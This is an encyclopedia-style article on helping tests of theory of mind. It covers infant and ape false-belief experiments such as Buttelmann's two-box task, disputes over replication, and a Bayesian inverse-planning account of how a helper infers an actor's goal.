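# Helping tests of theory of mind: what an agent's help reveals about the beliefs and goals it attributes to others

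## What a helping test can show about belief and goal attribution

A helping test is an experiment in which one agent has the chance to help another, and researchers use the help it gives as evidence of the goals and beliefs it attributes to the other. Developmental psychologists devised the method for children too young to answer questions about other people's thoughts. Computer scientists have since applied it to artificial agents, including programs in simulated worlds, robots and systems built on language models.

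A woman puts a toy in a red box and leaves the room. While she is out, a child watches someone move the toy to a blue box beside it. The woman comes back and pulls at the lid of the red box, which will not open. She did not see the move, so she is almost certainly after the toy, and the child can help by fetching it from the blue box. If she had stayed and watched the move, she would know the toy was in the blue box, so she could hardly be after it when she pulled at the red box in the same way. She would have to want the red box open for some other reason, perhaps to put something in it, and the child could help by opening the lid.

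The child in this scene is the *helper*, the agent under test. The woman is the *actor*, who pursues an unstated goal. The scene draws on a two-box experiment that Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello (2009) report in *Eighteen-month-old infants show false belief understanding in an active helping paradigm*. Most of their 18-month-olds gave the help that fitted the actor's belief. *Ontogenetic steps of understanding beliefs* (Moll, Ni and Stekeler-Weithofer, 2022) lists later attempts that replicated the result only partially or failed to replicate it.

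### Goals, false beliefs and ignorance

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term *theory of mind* in a study of a chimpanzee, defining it as the attribution of mental states to oneself and to others. They called it a "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because inferring them makes it possible to predict behaviour. For helping tests, the definition also needs to cover responses to behaviour, so theory of mind here means the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs and goals to others and to use them to explain, predict or *respond to* what others do.

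Attributing a goal to someone means taking a view of what they are trying to bring about. This can be done without any view of what they know, but Premack and Woodruff's chimpanzee study illustrates how hard it is to test for one without the other. A chimpanzee named Sarah watched videotapes of a human actor struggling to get bananas that were out of reach in various ways. She then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and was correct on 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff thought that she had attributed both a purpose and knowledge to the actor. But they granted that the experiment could not rule out a simpler explanation, that Sarah understood what the actor wanted and picked what she would have done in his place, which would not require any view of what he knew. Nothing in the scenes misled the actor, so his beliefs never differed from the facts.

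When the actor has a false belief that the helper knows to be wrong, such as the woman's belief that the toy is still in the red box, a helper who considers that belief would act differently from one who considers only the facts. True beliefs are less informative because a subject can often get the right answer from the facts alone. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), which tests whether language models can plan actions that give others particular beliefs, describes this as a common argument that true-belief questions do not require theory of mind. Helping tests still need a true-belief condition, for reasons explained below.

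An ignorant actor never saw where anyone put the toy, so she has no belief about its location and might look anywhere, whereas a mistaken actor looks in the particular wrong place where she believes it is. Buttelmann and colleagues picture the difference as a thought bubble, which is blank for ignorance and contains a toy in a box for false belief. The distinction matters for interpreting almost every result in this field, because a subject that tracks only who knows what and who doesn't can often help correctly without attributing a false belief.

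### Asking and watching

The classic test of whether a child understands false belief asks for a prediction. In the Sally–Anne task, a doll called Sally puts her toy in a basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look. The right answer is the basket, but a child who answers from her own knowledge of the scene says the box. Control questions check that the child has followed the story and knows where the toy really is, so that confusion about either cannot explain a wrong answer.

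Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner ran the first version of the false-belief test in 1983, using a story about a boy called Maxi and some chocolate. *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) recounts that none of their 3-year-olds passed. A later meta-analysis found that fewer than 20 per cent of children passed at two and a half years, and about half by three and a half. These results replicate well, but their meaning is less settled because the question also demands language, memory and the self-control not to blurt out where the toy is. Perner and Johannes Roessler have offered another explanation of the errors, the *teleological account*, on which young children make sense of action through objective reasons. If the toy is in the box, Sally has good reason to go to the box. On this account, a 3-year-old who says she will go there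 is reasoning soundly from the facts but not considering what Sally believes.

Infants and apes cannot answer such questions. *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) lists three indirect measures that psychologists use instead: violation of expectation, anticipatory looking and active helping. The first two record where infants look and for how long.

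A violation-of-expectation study measures how long an infant looks at an event, on the assumption that surprising events hold attention longer. In the best-known example, by Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon in 2005, 15-month-olds looked longer when an agent who had not seen a toy being moved reached for its actual location. An anticipatory-looking study records where the infant looks before the agent acts. Victoria Southgate and colleagues reported in 2007 that 25-month-olds looked towards the place where a mistaken actor would expect to find a ball. The experimenters had already removed the ball from the scene, so the infants were not simply looking at the ball.

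Later studies have cast doubt on both measures. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) tried to build on the violation-of-expectation results but could not reproduce them. Their looking times were consistent with infants having no clear expectation about what a mistaken agent would do, and they suggest that 18-month-olds may track knowledge and ignorance without consistently representing what others believe. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021) concluded that the anticipatory-looking procedure does not reliably elicit predictions from 2-year-olds, and so cannot assess their understanding of false belief. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, tested an easier contrast, between knowledge and ignorance, across many laboratories. The anticipatory looks of 703 adults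 differed between the two conditions, but those of 521 toddlers did not, even though toddlers in the pilot studies had anticipated simple goal-directed actions.

Even a looking result that replicated reliably would be weak evidence of belief attribution. Moll and colleagues point out that an infant may just notice that an agent's behaviour doesn't match what she saw earlier, and find that curious. Looking tests don't require the infant to act on the mismatch.

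### From help to belief

Helping asks for a different inference. In the Sally–Anne task the child knows Sally's goal and has to work out her next action. In a helping test the action is in plain view and the *goal* is missing. The helper has to combine what the actor does with what she believes in order to find out what she is after. The experimenter's reasoning then runs as follows:

1. The helper sees the actor do the same thing in both conditions: she walks to the red box and pulls at the lid.
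2. The conditions differ in whether she saw the toy move, and therefore in where she believes it to be.
3. Her belief determines which goal explains the pull. If she thinks that the toy is in the red box, she is trying to get the toy. If she knows that it is gone, she wants the box open for something else.
4. The two goals call for different help: bringing the toy, or opening the red box.
5. So if the helper's choice changes with the condition, and nothing else could have changed it, the helper was responding to the actor's belief.

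The evidence that a helper takes the actor's belief into account is that its help changes between the false-belief and true-belief conditions. A helper that always fetches the toy, perhaps because it likes the toy, gets the false-belief condition right, and one that always joins in with whatever the actor is doing gets the true-belief condition right. Buttelmann and colleagues use the change between conditions to argue against the suggestion that infants were simply drawn to the toy. In the true-belief condition, where the actor had stayed in the room, most of the 18-month-olds went to the empty box, even though the toy was just as attractive.

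Step 5 holds only if several things are true of the helper and the scene. The helper must want to help, and many infants do not, at least in a laboratory with an unfamiliar man and two boxes. Buttelmann and colleagues analysed 50 infants at 18 months and 50 at 16 months, after excluding a further 18 and 26 who never helped. With an artificial agent, the designer supplies the motive through a reward or an instruction, which also needs care. Nguyen and colleagues penalised every act of assistance during training so that their assistant would learn to help efficiently. An agent trained this way may hold back because it has misread the actor or because it has judged that helping is not worth the penalty.

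The helper must also be able to help, because a child who knows which box to open but cannot work the catch looks the same as one who does not know. So the experimenters taught the children to lock and unlock the boxes beforehand, while the actor was out of the room, and counted a touch as a choice if an infant failed to open the lid.

The helper must also know the true state of the world. If the child had missed the move too, she might open the red box to get the toy for the woman. That would be a sensible way to help, given that she had made the same mistake as the woman, but it would be scored the same as the response of a helper who had failed to notice the woman's false belief.

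Finally, the helper must have no other cue to the goal. If the actor asks for the toy, glances at the blue box or tugs harder when she wants the toy, the helper can choose correctly without considering her beliefs. In the two-box experiment, the actor sat back after pulling, midway between the boxes, and looked only at the floor and at the child's face. Some cues are harder to remove, such as the actor's absence during the move in one condition and her presence in the other. A helper could in principle respond to that difference by following a rule that doesn't involve belief. In *Social Cognition Paradigms ex Machinas*, a review of 21 such tasks from research on humans and animals, Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2021) warn that it is easy to design a task that looks like a test of theory of mind but can be solved using simple perceptual cues.

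The true-belief actor also needs a believable reason to want an empty box open, a requirement that is easy to overlook. If the helper can't think of one, its best guess may still be that she wants the toy in both conditions, and it might hand over the toy every time even if it tracked her beliefs perfectly. A numerical model of the helper therefore has to include the *goal prior*, which is how likely the helper thinks each goal is before seeing what the actor tries to do.

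### What helping adds, and what it costs

A prediction task can show that a subject can report what someone else believes, while a helping test requires the subject to use that belief to decide how to help. A helper might correctly say that a woman thinks the toy is in the red box, then open the red box for her even though the toy is elsewhere. Recent work on artificial agents treats reporting and helping as different abilities. *MindZero* (2026), which trains models to infer people's mental states as they act, evaluates question answering and proactive assistance separately in grid-worlds and simulated households. Assistance is more demanding in one respect, because the model has to infer what the person wants early enough to help.

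A helping test can also test *restraint*, the ability to give no help when the actor needs none. For example, someone may be wrong about where the apples are but not need one. In the robot tests of *MindHelper* (2026), the robot is supposed to stay silent even when it detects a false belief, and to step in only once the belief blocks what the person is trying to do. The Sally–Anne task can't test restraint because the child always has to answer.

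Researchers disagree about whether successful help also shows that the helper understands the actor to be *mistaken*. Buttelmann and colleagues hold that it does, because a child who thought the actor was merely ignorant would have no reason to fetch the toy. On this *mentalist account*, the helper works out the actor's goal from the content of her belief. Moll and colleagues think the child has to grasp the actor's goal and how her earlier experiences shape what she does, but need not represent her as mistaken. They call this practical belief understanding and judge it by whether the response suits the situation. They distinguish it from theoretical belief understanding, which they judge by truth and which appears in prediction tasks at the age of four or five. Buttelmann and colleagues' case against the ignorance explanation looks weaker than they suggest. A child could reason, without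 attributing a false belief, that people who put a toy away and come back usually want it, and that someone who missed the move needs it brought to her. A change in help between the two conditions is therefore good evidence that the helper takes account of what the actor has seen, but showing that the helper represents the content of her belief requires further controls.

Failures in a helping test are hard to interpret. A wrong or missing response may reflect a lack of motivation or skill, just as a wrong answer in the Sally–Anne task may reflect weak language or memory. The 16-month-olds in the two-box experiment did no better than chance in the true-belief condition. Buttelmann and colleagues could not tell whether these infants lacked a full command of false belief, had too little experience of helping, or could not resist going for the toy.

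Simulation removes part of this difficulty. A *grid-world* is a simulated world of square cells in which agents move one cell at a time and can perceive, carry and open things. The scene with the boxes is easy to recreate in a grid-world. In the version by Nguyen and colleagues, the actor sees a door of the colour it wants, leaves to collect the matching key, and returns to find that the door has swapped places with another. *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025), a study of how people judge statements about an agent's beliefs, uses a similar world of keys, doors and boxes, in which the agent sometimes opens an empty box.

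Such worlds suit helping tests because the experimenter decides exactly which cells the actor can see, and so knows what it has had the chance to learn. Two episodes can be identical in every visible step and differ only in whether the actor saw the change. A human actor pulling at a lid can't quite guarantee that. A computer can also run thousands of episodes, with as many variants and controls as the experimenter wants to write.

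## The experiments with children and apes

Buttelmann and colleagues tried their two-box procedure on 24 children aged two and a half before using it with infants of 16 and 18 months. Most later helping tests have borrowed from this procedure or tried to fix its problems. Much of the disagreement about these tests is over small things that the adults did or said.

### The two-box protocol

Two adults took part: a man who played the actor, and a woman who assisted him and sat beside the child. The child sat on a cushion a metre from two wooden boxes, one yellow and one pink. Each had a hinged lid with a handle on top, and a wooden pin pushed into a hole at the front would lock it. The session then ran as follows:

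1. The actor lifted each lid twice, showing great interest in the empty boxes. He said that he was going to get another toy, and left.
2. While he was out, the assistant taught the child to work the pins. They carried on until the child had opened each box twice without help.
3. The actor came back with a stuffed caterpillar and showed it off for about 90 seconds. He looked at one box, then at the other, and put the caterpillar in the second.
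4. The assistant took the child over to the boxes, moved the caterpillar to the other box and pinned both lids shut. In the false-belief condition the actor had just gone out, saying that he had forgotten his keys, and she treated the move as a trick on him, giggling and watching the door. In the true-belief condition he sat behind the boxes and said "Aha" at each step, but looked away to tie his shoes whenever she pushed in a pin.
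5. The actor walked over from the door, looked briefly at both boxes, knelt behind the empty one and gave its handle two short pulls. He said "Hm", sat back between the boxes and looked disappointed. In the true-belief condition he had first got up to close the door, so that he started from the same place in both.

From then on the child could go to the boxes at any time. If the child hesitated, the adults gave gradually more direct prompts. After ten seconds the assistant said, "Go on, you can help him!", and repeated it five seconds later. Then, at five-second intervals, the actor asked the child for help, the assistant offered to come along, and the actor asked the child to "open a box". With the infants, a parent then said, "Go on, help him!" If that failed, the parent got up, offered a hand and let the infant lead the way. None of these prompts mentioned the toy or favoured either box.

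The first box a child opened or touched counted as the child's choice. A second coder, who did not know which condition each child was in, scored every trial and agreed every time.

Steps 1 and 4 help to explain why the true-belief actor might want an empty box open. He had enjoyed lifting the lids when the boxes were empty, and he had not seen the pins go in, so he might simply be puzzled that a lid no longer opened. It is unclear whether a child of 18 months would infer this.

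One of the older children told the actor where the caterpillar was as he came through the door. When he pulled at the empty box anyway, she opened it for him. Buttelmann and colleagues left her out of the analysis because, by telling him, she had in effect put herself in the true-belief condition. He was no longer mistaken, and she helped him accordingly.

### Results by age

The table gives the number of children at each age who went to the box with the toy in it.

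| Age | Actor had not seen the move | Actor had seen the move |
|---|---|---|
| 2½ years | 10 of 12 (83%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| 18 months | 18 of 25 (72%) | 4 of 25 (16%) |
| 16 months | 20 of 25 (80%) | 11 of 25 (44%) |

At 18 months, 72 per cent of the children chose the toy's box in the false-belief condition and 84 per cent chose the box the actor had tried in the true-belief condition, both better than chance. The 16-month-olds also chose differently in the two conditions, but in the true-belief condition, when the actor had seen the move, they split almost evenly between the boxes.

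The children's speech and pointing followed the same pattern. Seven of the twelve 2½-year-olds in the false-belief condition tried to tell the actor where the toy had gone, compared with one of the twelve in the true-belief condition. Ten infants pointed out or otherwise communicated the toy's location in the false-belief condition, compared with four in the true-belief condition. Six infants in the true-belief condition pointed at the pin of the box the actor was struggling with, compared with two in the false-belief condition. These numbers are small, but they are hard to explain by a liking for the caterpillar, because a child who only wanted the toy would have no reason to show the actor a pin.

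The table includes only infants who helped without a parent. Another 10 at 18 months and 22 at 16 months helped only once a parent went with them, and 18 of the older infants and 26 of the younger never helped. About two-thirds of the older group and half of the younger group therefore helped unaided. The results hardly changed when the parent-assisted infants were included. At 18 months, 23 of 31 in this larger sample chose the box with the toy in the false-belief condition, and 23 of 29 chose the box the adult had tried in the true-belief condition.

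More infants dropped out because of fussiness, adults' errors or attempts to grab the caterpillar during the move. Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues (2018), in *Do infants understand false beliefs?*, put the total loss at 54 per cent of the infants tested. The published percentages therefore cover only infants who were willing to walk up to an unfamiliar man's boxes, and nobody knows how the others would have chosen.

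### A box with the wrong contents

The two-box test has two weaknesses that its inventors later tried to remove. The assistant behaved sneakily only in the false-belief condition, which may have drawn attention to the toy. A child might also pass the test without attributing a belief to anyone, by using the rule of thumb that people look for things where they last saw them.

Buttelmann, Over and colleagues (2014), in *Eighteen-month-olds understand false beliefs in an unexpected-contents task*, used a box with unexpected contents instead of moving an object. An assistant fetched three boxes, one at a time, each covered in pictures of toy building blocks and containing a block. The actor built a small tower with the blocks. The fourth box looked the same but contained a spoon. The actor was present when the assistant opened it in the true-belief condition, but had left the room in the false-belief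 condition. The assistant acted equally surprised in both conditions and did not behave sneakily in either.

In both conditions, the actor then came in from outside carrying an empty bowl. She put it down next to the tower, said "Now I'm looking for ..." without finishing the sentence, and reached towards the fourth box on its shelf. The assistant uncovered another block and another spoon and told the infant to get "it" for the actor. Presumably, an actor who knows the box holds a spoon wants a spoon for her bowl, while one who has only seen blocks come out of such boxes wants another block for her tower.

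Of the 18 infants in each condition, 12 gave the object that fitted the actor's belief. The difference between conditions was just significant (p = .046), but would not have been if one infant had picked the other object. Guessing could easily produce 12 out of 18 in a single condition. Another 21 infants had dropped out, 11 of them because they took an object for themselves or gave it to a parent. With those 11 included, the difference was no longer significant (p = .092).

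The design is better than the evidence it produced. The bowl and the tower make both goals plausible, whereas the original task did not make the goal involving the empty box fully plausible. The actor had also never seen a block in the fourth box, so the infant had to infer her belief from her experience of similar boxes. Buttelmann and colleagues argue that an infant relying on rules would need three to pass both tasks, one for the moved toy and two for the misleading box, while belief attribution alone would explain success on both. That argument depends on how one counts rules. A single looser rule, that people expect what they have experienced, would explain much of the infants' behavior in both tasks. Buttelmann and colleagues mention a similar proposal by Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill, that infants keep track of what others have registered without representing beliefs as such.

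### Requests and warnings

In both of these tests, the infant has to work out what the actor is trying to do. In a task that Victoria Southgate, Coralie Chevallier and Gergely Csibra published in 2010, the infant has to work out which object the actor is asking for. *Actions do not speak louder than words* (Wenzel, Dörrenberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. The actor shows the infant two unfamiliar objects, puts one in each of two boxes and leaves. A second person swaps the objects. The actor, who may or may not have watched the swap, then points at one of the boxes, says there is a "Sefo" in it and asks the infant to get it for her.

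If the actor saw the swap, she means the object that is now in the box she points at. If she missed it, she means the object she put there herself, which is now in the other box, so the infant has to go to the box she is not pointing at. Because both boxes contain an object, the question of why anyone would want an empty box opened does not arise. Southgate and colleagues tested 60 infants aged 17 months in three experiments with different wordings, and in each the infants mostly chose the box that fitted what the actor had seen.

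In the first two experiments, the actor asked, "Do you remember what I put in here?" An infant who understood the sentence could find the right object without thinking about her beliefs, because what she had put in that box was now in the other one. The third experiment used the question "Do you know what's in here?" and gave the same result.

A helper can also step in before the actor has done anything wrong. This requires a prediction, as the Sally–Anne task does, but the infant makes it by acting rather than by answering a question. In *Eighteen- and 24-month-old infants correct others in anticipation of action mistakes*, Knudsen and Liszkowski (2012) found that infants spontaneously intervened when an adult was about to make a mistake. Their companion study, *18-month-olds predict specific action mistakes through attribution of false belief, not ignorance*, addressed the ignorance explanation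 by testing whether 18-month-olds would inform an adult about one of two locations in particular, depending on where she believed her toy to be. Infants should single out one location when warning a mistaken adult, but not when warning an ignorant one. Knudsen and Liszkowski concluded that the infants were responding to false belief.

Tauzin, Call and Gergely (2024), in *Infants Produce Optimally Informative Points to Satisfy the Epistemic Needs*, studied a related kind of help, though here the adult asked for it. They showed 18-month-olds a toy that set off lights and music when an adult dropped it into a tube, and a second toy that did nothing. One adult put both toys under identical cups, one behind the other from where the infant sat. Another adult swapped the toys. In one condition the first adult left before the swap, and in the other she left after watching it. When she came back she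 asked, "Where is it? Show it to me!"

Infants pointed at the right toy on 75 per cent of trials when the adult had missed the swap and on 51 per cent when she had seen it. When the right toy was under the far cup, an ordinary point might seem to be aimed at the near one, so the infants sometimes took the trouble to raise an arm or point from the side. They did this in 54 per cent of cases when the adult had missed the swap and about 20 per cent when she had seen it.

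The adult left the room in both conditions, so the infants could not have relied on her absence alone. But an infant who knew only that she had missed something would also point more carefully. Tauzin and colleagues therefore compared the misinformed adult with an ignorant one from their previous experiment, for whom infants had pointed correctly on 70 per cent of trials. The difference of five percentage points was just significant, but the comparison was exploratory and between different groups of infants, so it only weakly supports the idea that 18-month-olds distinguish error from ignorance. The infants also presumably wanted to see the lights themselves, so their pointing may have been partly a request.

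### Great apes

In *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues (2017) adapted the two-box test for 34 apes at Leipzig Zoo: 23 chimpanzees, 5 bonobos and 6 orangutans. The boxes stood outside the enclosure on sliding tables, and an ape could unlock one by moving a bolt. Each ape first practised on empty boxes and on boxes containing a bunch of keys, and got a grape for each one it unlocked. Six chimpanzees and two bonobos did not complete this training and were not tested.

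In the test, the human actor put a rattling orange box into one of the two containers, and an assistant moved it to the other either while he was away or while he watched. He then tugged at the empty container, made a helpless gesture, pushed both containers within the ape's reach and bowed his head to avoid hinting at the answer. Each ape had six test trials, all in the same condition. It got a grape whichever container it unlocked, so it could not learn the right answer from the reward, and its choices did not improve over the six trials.

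The apes unlocked the container with the object in it on 76.5 per cent of trials when the actor had missed the move, and on 53.1 per cent when he had seen it. The difference is real but smaller than in 18-month-old human infants. The apes' choices differed from chance in the false-belief condition, but when the actor knew that the container was empty they chose at random, much like the 16-month-olds. Buttelmann and colleagues suggest that apes may find it hard to imagine a goal with no object attached to it, such as opening an empty box, which is again the problem of the believable reason.

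A second experiment, with 29 of the same apes, tested whether they were following a rule that someone who doesn't know where his object is must be looking for it. In an ignorance condition, the actor handed the object to the assistant and left before she put it anywhere. Apes following this rule would fetch the object as often for the ignorant actor as for the mistaken one. They chose the container holding the object on 72 per cent of trials for the mistaken actor and 50 per cent for the ignorant one.

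That is the most direct evidence in the two-box experiments against an explanation based on ignorance alone, but the two conditions differed in other ways. Before leaving, the mistaken actor leaned over the box and said twice, "The object is in here," while the ignorant actor leaned over it and said twice, "The box is made of wood." The mistaken actor had therefore shown an interest in the object, and the ignorant actor in the box, before each came back and tugged at the box. The assistant also moved the object sneakily only in the condition with the mistaken actor. An ape could have used either difference to guess what the actor wanted, without representing where he thought the object was.

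Apes did worse in an earlier study by Tauzin and colleagues that used pointing. They changed their gestures when a less attractive piece of food was in the way of the one they wanted, but they did not point more carefully for a person who hadn't seen the food being hidden than for one who had. Tauzin and colleagues take this to mean that apes can take account of what others know when predicting their actions, but not when informing them.

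### Attempts to repeat the two-box result

The first independent attempts to repeat the two-box experiment appeared about eight years after the original. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues sort them into partial replications and null results. In three studies, by Fizke and colleagues, Oktay-Gür and colleagues, and Priewasser and colleagues, children's choices depended on whether the actor had seen the move, as in the original, but the children did not perform above chance in each condition separately.

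Poulin-Dubois and colleagues call this pattern ambiguous because children could produce it by tracking only who knows what. They are right, but this explanation also fits the original result, and above-chance performance in each condition does not rule the explanation out. These three studies did reproduce the main evidence, the change in help between conditions, although more weakly.

Crivello and Poulin-Dubois (2018) found no effect. They had infants choose at a table, partly because the original study had lost so many when they had to walk to the boxes. Their first experiment had 41 infants in the false-belief condition, compared with 25 in the original, and 37 per cent succeeded. In the second experiment they moved the boxes slightly further away, and the success rate rose to 58 per cent, which was still no better than chance. Powell and colleagues, whose looking-time results appear earlier,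 also tried a version of the helping task. FORRT, an open-science organisation that keeps an atlas of replications, also lists their work as a replication of Knudsen and Liszkowski's study of 18- and 24-month-olds, with a mixed outcome.

### The exchange of 2018

Several of these studies appeared in a special issue of *Cognitive Development*. Renée Baillargeon, David Buttelmann and Victoria Southgate, whose own findings were at stake, responded with a commentary. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues, fifteen researchers in all, then replied. Many of them had run the failed replications, so both sides had an interest in the outcome.

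The commentary's main point about the helping task was that Crivello and Poulin-Dubois had changed it in ways that mattered. They placed the boxes so close that infants might have grabbed one on impulse. The reply concedes that infants did better when the boxes were farther away, but notes that they never performed above chance and that few touched both boxes at once, as an impulsive child might. It adds that having infants walk to the boxes also has drawbacks, because they can change their minds on the way. Buttelmann confirmed in private correspondence that some infants in the original study did so, though the 2009 paper does not report how many.

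The commentary also suggested that the sample was too small, and that infants who had already done other tasks with the actor might have treated him differently. The reply answered that the new false-belief sample was larger than the original, and that infants are known to be more willing to help familiar adults.

The commentary's argument about distance is stronger than the reply implies. A rise from 37 to 58 per cent after a small change in layout suggests that the layout affects what infants do, and a test this sensitive to where the boxes stand may miss an ability that is there. But the same sensitivity counts against the original finding. If the effect appears only at certain distances, with certain adults and after half the infants are lost from the sample, it is hard to know in advance which version of the test measures belief tracking.

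The two sides disagreed more deeply about how to weigh a published success against a later failure. Baillargeon and colleagues cited more than 30 papers reporting early false-belief understanding. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues replied that the number of positive papers means little when failures tend to stay unpublished and a few laboratories produce most of the successes. Of 15 publications using the violation-of-expectation method, 11 came from Baillargeon and her former students. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues argue that the original results deserve no special standing for having come first, though they do not claim that those results were false positives.

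They also asked for a stricter kind of agreement between tests. If looking, pointing and helping all draw on one ability, infants who do well on one test should tend to do well on the others. Standard verbal false-belief tasks correlate in this way, but the few studies that had looked for such a correlation among infant tasks had not found one.

Even a reliable result may not be about belief. In one example from the reply, infants produced the looking pattern of the classic violation-of-expectation study when a toy crane replaced the human actor, although adults did not attribute any beliefs to the crane. The two-box test has faced similar objections. Priewasser and colleagues added a third box that was always empty and found the same difference in helping, even though the actor's false belief no longer explained what he was doing. Allen argued that the social situation influenced the infants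 more than the actor's mental states did. Buttelmann (2017) replied to Allen in *Calling for Careful Designs for the Evaluation of Interactive Behavioral Measures*.

### The Sefo task in two laboratories

Poulin-Dubois and colleagues considered the Sefo task easier to interpret than the two-box task because its two conditions were better matched, but its results have been harder to replicate. Dörrenberg and colleagues found no difference between conditions in 2-year-olds. Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues tested only the false-belief condition and found that 3- and 4-year-olds chose at chance.

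Király and colleagues had more success with a version in which the actor wore sunglasses during the swap, and the children discovered either before or afterwards whether she could see through them. Three-year-olds chose correctly even when they found out afterwards and had to revise what they thought she had seen, but eighteen-month-olds did not. However, the actor in that study asked "Do you remember what I put in here?", so the older children may have simply answered the question.

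Wenzel and colleagues ran the largest set of tests, in laboratories in Göttingen and Hamburg. They first tested 48 infants aged 17 months, twice as many as in any one of the original experiments. In the true-belief condition, 16 of 24 infants chose the box the actor had pointed at. In the false-belief condition, 15 of 24 chose that box, although it was the wrong answer. The infants who continued for three trials, with feedback after each, did not improve.

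The replication followed the original closely but not exactly. Many of the infants struggled with the warm-up, in which they had to bring familiar objects on request, and 20 of the 48 passed only under a more lenient rule, though those 20 did no worse in the test than the others. The actor also asked "Do you know what's in here?" without using the word "Sefo". Southgate and colleagues had used that question with the new word, and a different question without it, but never that question without the word. It would be surprising if this explained the failure, since their infants had succeeded with all three original wordings.

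Older children did even worse when the actor was mistaken. Among 2-year-olds given the standard procedure, 19 of 20 in each condition chose the box the actor had pointed at. Wenzel and colleagues then tried to make the request more sensible. In one version a table blocked the actor's way, giving her a reason to ask for help, and in another she came back with a machine that worked with the objects she wanted. The children still mostly chose the box she pointed at, as did all 24 children aged around four.

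Adults who watched a video of the same scene mostly picked the object in the other box, and their choices correlated with their answers to direct questions about what the actor believed. The task can therefore measure belief attribution in people who can handle the task's other demands. Wenzel and colleagues think young children may struggle to ignore an adult's pointing, in which case the task would underestimate their ability to attribute beliefs.

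Of the 24 three-year-olds in the false-belief condition, six told the actor about the second person's visit, and five of those six then chose the right box. None of the children told her about the visit when she had seen it all. At least a few children evidently noticed that she had missed something and acted on it. A test that makes children weigh the actor's belief against where she points will miss others who noticed this but chose the box she pointed to.

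### Belief or perceptual access

*Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?* (Barone, Wenzel and colleagues, 2022) reports a successful replication that still left much undecided. It used a task that Garnham and Perner devised in 2001 for children aged two and a half to four. A character lives in a puppet house with two slides, each leading to a box. The child knows that the character wants something from one of the boxes, and has to move a mat to the foot of the slide the character will come down, so that the character lands safely. Like the Sally–Anne task, this is a prediction test, but the child gives the prediction by helping.

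Barone and colleagues used a hungry bear and gave each child a sieve to catch her with. If the child held the sieve under the wrong slide during practice, the bear fell on the table and hurt herself. The researchers tested 81 children, 50 around three years old and 31 around four. Each child did three kinds of trial. In one, the bear saw the food go into one box and then move to the other. In another, she saw only the first step, and in the third she saw neither.

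The third condition, in which the bear is ignorant, distinguishes between two explanations. If children attribute beliefs to the bear, they should put the sieve under the slide to the empty box when she is mistaken, and have no preference when she is ignorant. They might instead follow a simpler rule: someone who saw what happened will get it right, and someone who didn't may not. In that case, they should treat the mistaken bear and the ignorant bear the same way.

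| What the bear saw | Sieve at the box with food | First look to the box with food |
|---|---|---|
| Food placed and moved (true belief) | 79% | 77% |
| Food placed only (false belief) | 46% | 43% |
| Neither (ignorance) | 65% | 51% |

As in the original finding, children looked and acted differently for a bear with a true belief and a bear with a false one. But their looks did not differ between the mistaken bear and an ignorant one. Neither did the time they took to decide or how often they changed their minds, although a child who attributes beliefs should have been less sure what to do for the ignorant bear. Barone and colleagues therefore conclude that children were probably tracking whether the bear had access to the facts.

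But the children did place the sieve differently for the two bears (p = .013), and this is the only measure that counts as help. Neither explanation fits the result neatly. If the children were attributing beliefs, they should have favoured the empty box for the mistaken bear, but they chose at random. The simpler rule predicts that they would treat both bears alike, but they favoured the box with the food for the ignorant bear. Barone and colleagues suggest that when there is no right answer, children choose the food's real location. This preference appeared among the children who failed a standard false-belief task but not among those who passed it.

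They also acknowledge that their ignorance condition may have been confusing. The bear could have overheard the conversation from inside the house, and the children had to choose a slide even though nothing indicated which one she would take. In both the false-belief and ignorance conditions, the experimenter asked the child to agree that the bear "hasn't seen what Tom did" (Tom was the puppet who moved the food). This prompt might lead children to think about what the bear had seen when they would otherwise have thought about what she believed.

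### Larger samples and other helpers

Both sides of the 2018 exchange agreed that many laboratories should run the same tests, with the design and analysis fixed beforehand. They planned to do this together in a project called ManyBabies2, starting with anticipatory looking and then moving to other measures, including interactive ones such as helping. The anticipatory-looking study by Schuwerk and colleagues came out of that project.

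*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, by Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, showed in late 2024 that large studies in which infants make an active choice are feasible. They tested 1,018 infants aged between five and a half and ten and a half months in 37 laboratories on five continents. Unlike a helping test, their study measured whether infants prefer a character who has helped another up a hill to one who has pushed the other down. About half (49 per cent) chose the helper, so there was no sign of a preference. Although the infants watched help and did not have to give any, only 567 of them yielded usable data, a loss of 44 per cent.

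Adults are easier to test in large numbers, and they can take the test on a screen. In *Mindreading by body*, 57 adults watched video clips modelled on the two-box experiment and clicked on a box to unlock it whenever the actor asked for help. They stood on a balance board so that the experimenters could record how they leaned as well as which box they chose.

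## Working out how each kind of helper would act

Much of the argument over the experiments with children began after the results were in, as each side worked out what its own explanation would have predicted. A designer can make these predictions before running an experiment by specifying how each kind of helper reasons and calculating what it would do in each condition. In the calculation, the helper first infers what the actor wants, then chooses the help that would benefit her most.

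### From action to goal, and from goal to help

Planning starts with a goal and looks for actions that would achieve it cheaply. An observer can use the same knowledge in the other direction, starting with the actions and working back to the goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, did this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. For a helping test, the rule is:

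P(goal | action, belief) ∝ P(action | goal, belief) × P(goal)

The term on the left is the *posterior*, the probability the helper gives a goal after seeing what the actor does and taking her belief into account. P(action | goal, belief) is the *likelihood*, the probability that someone with that goal and belief would act this way. P(goal) is the goal prior. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The helper multiplies the two terms on the right for each possible goal, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

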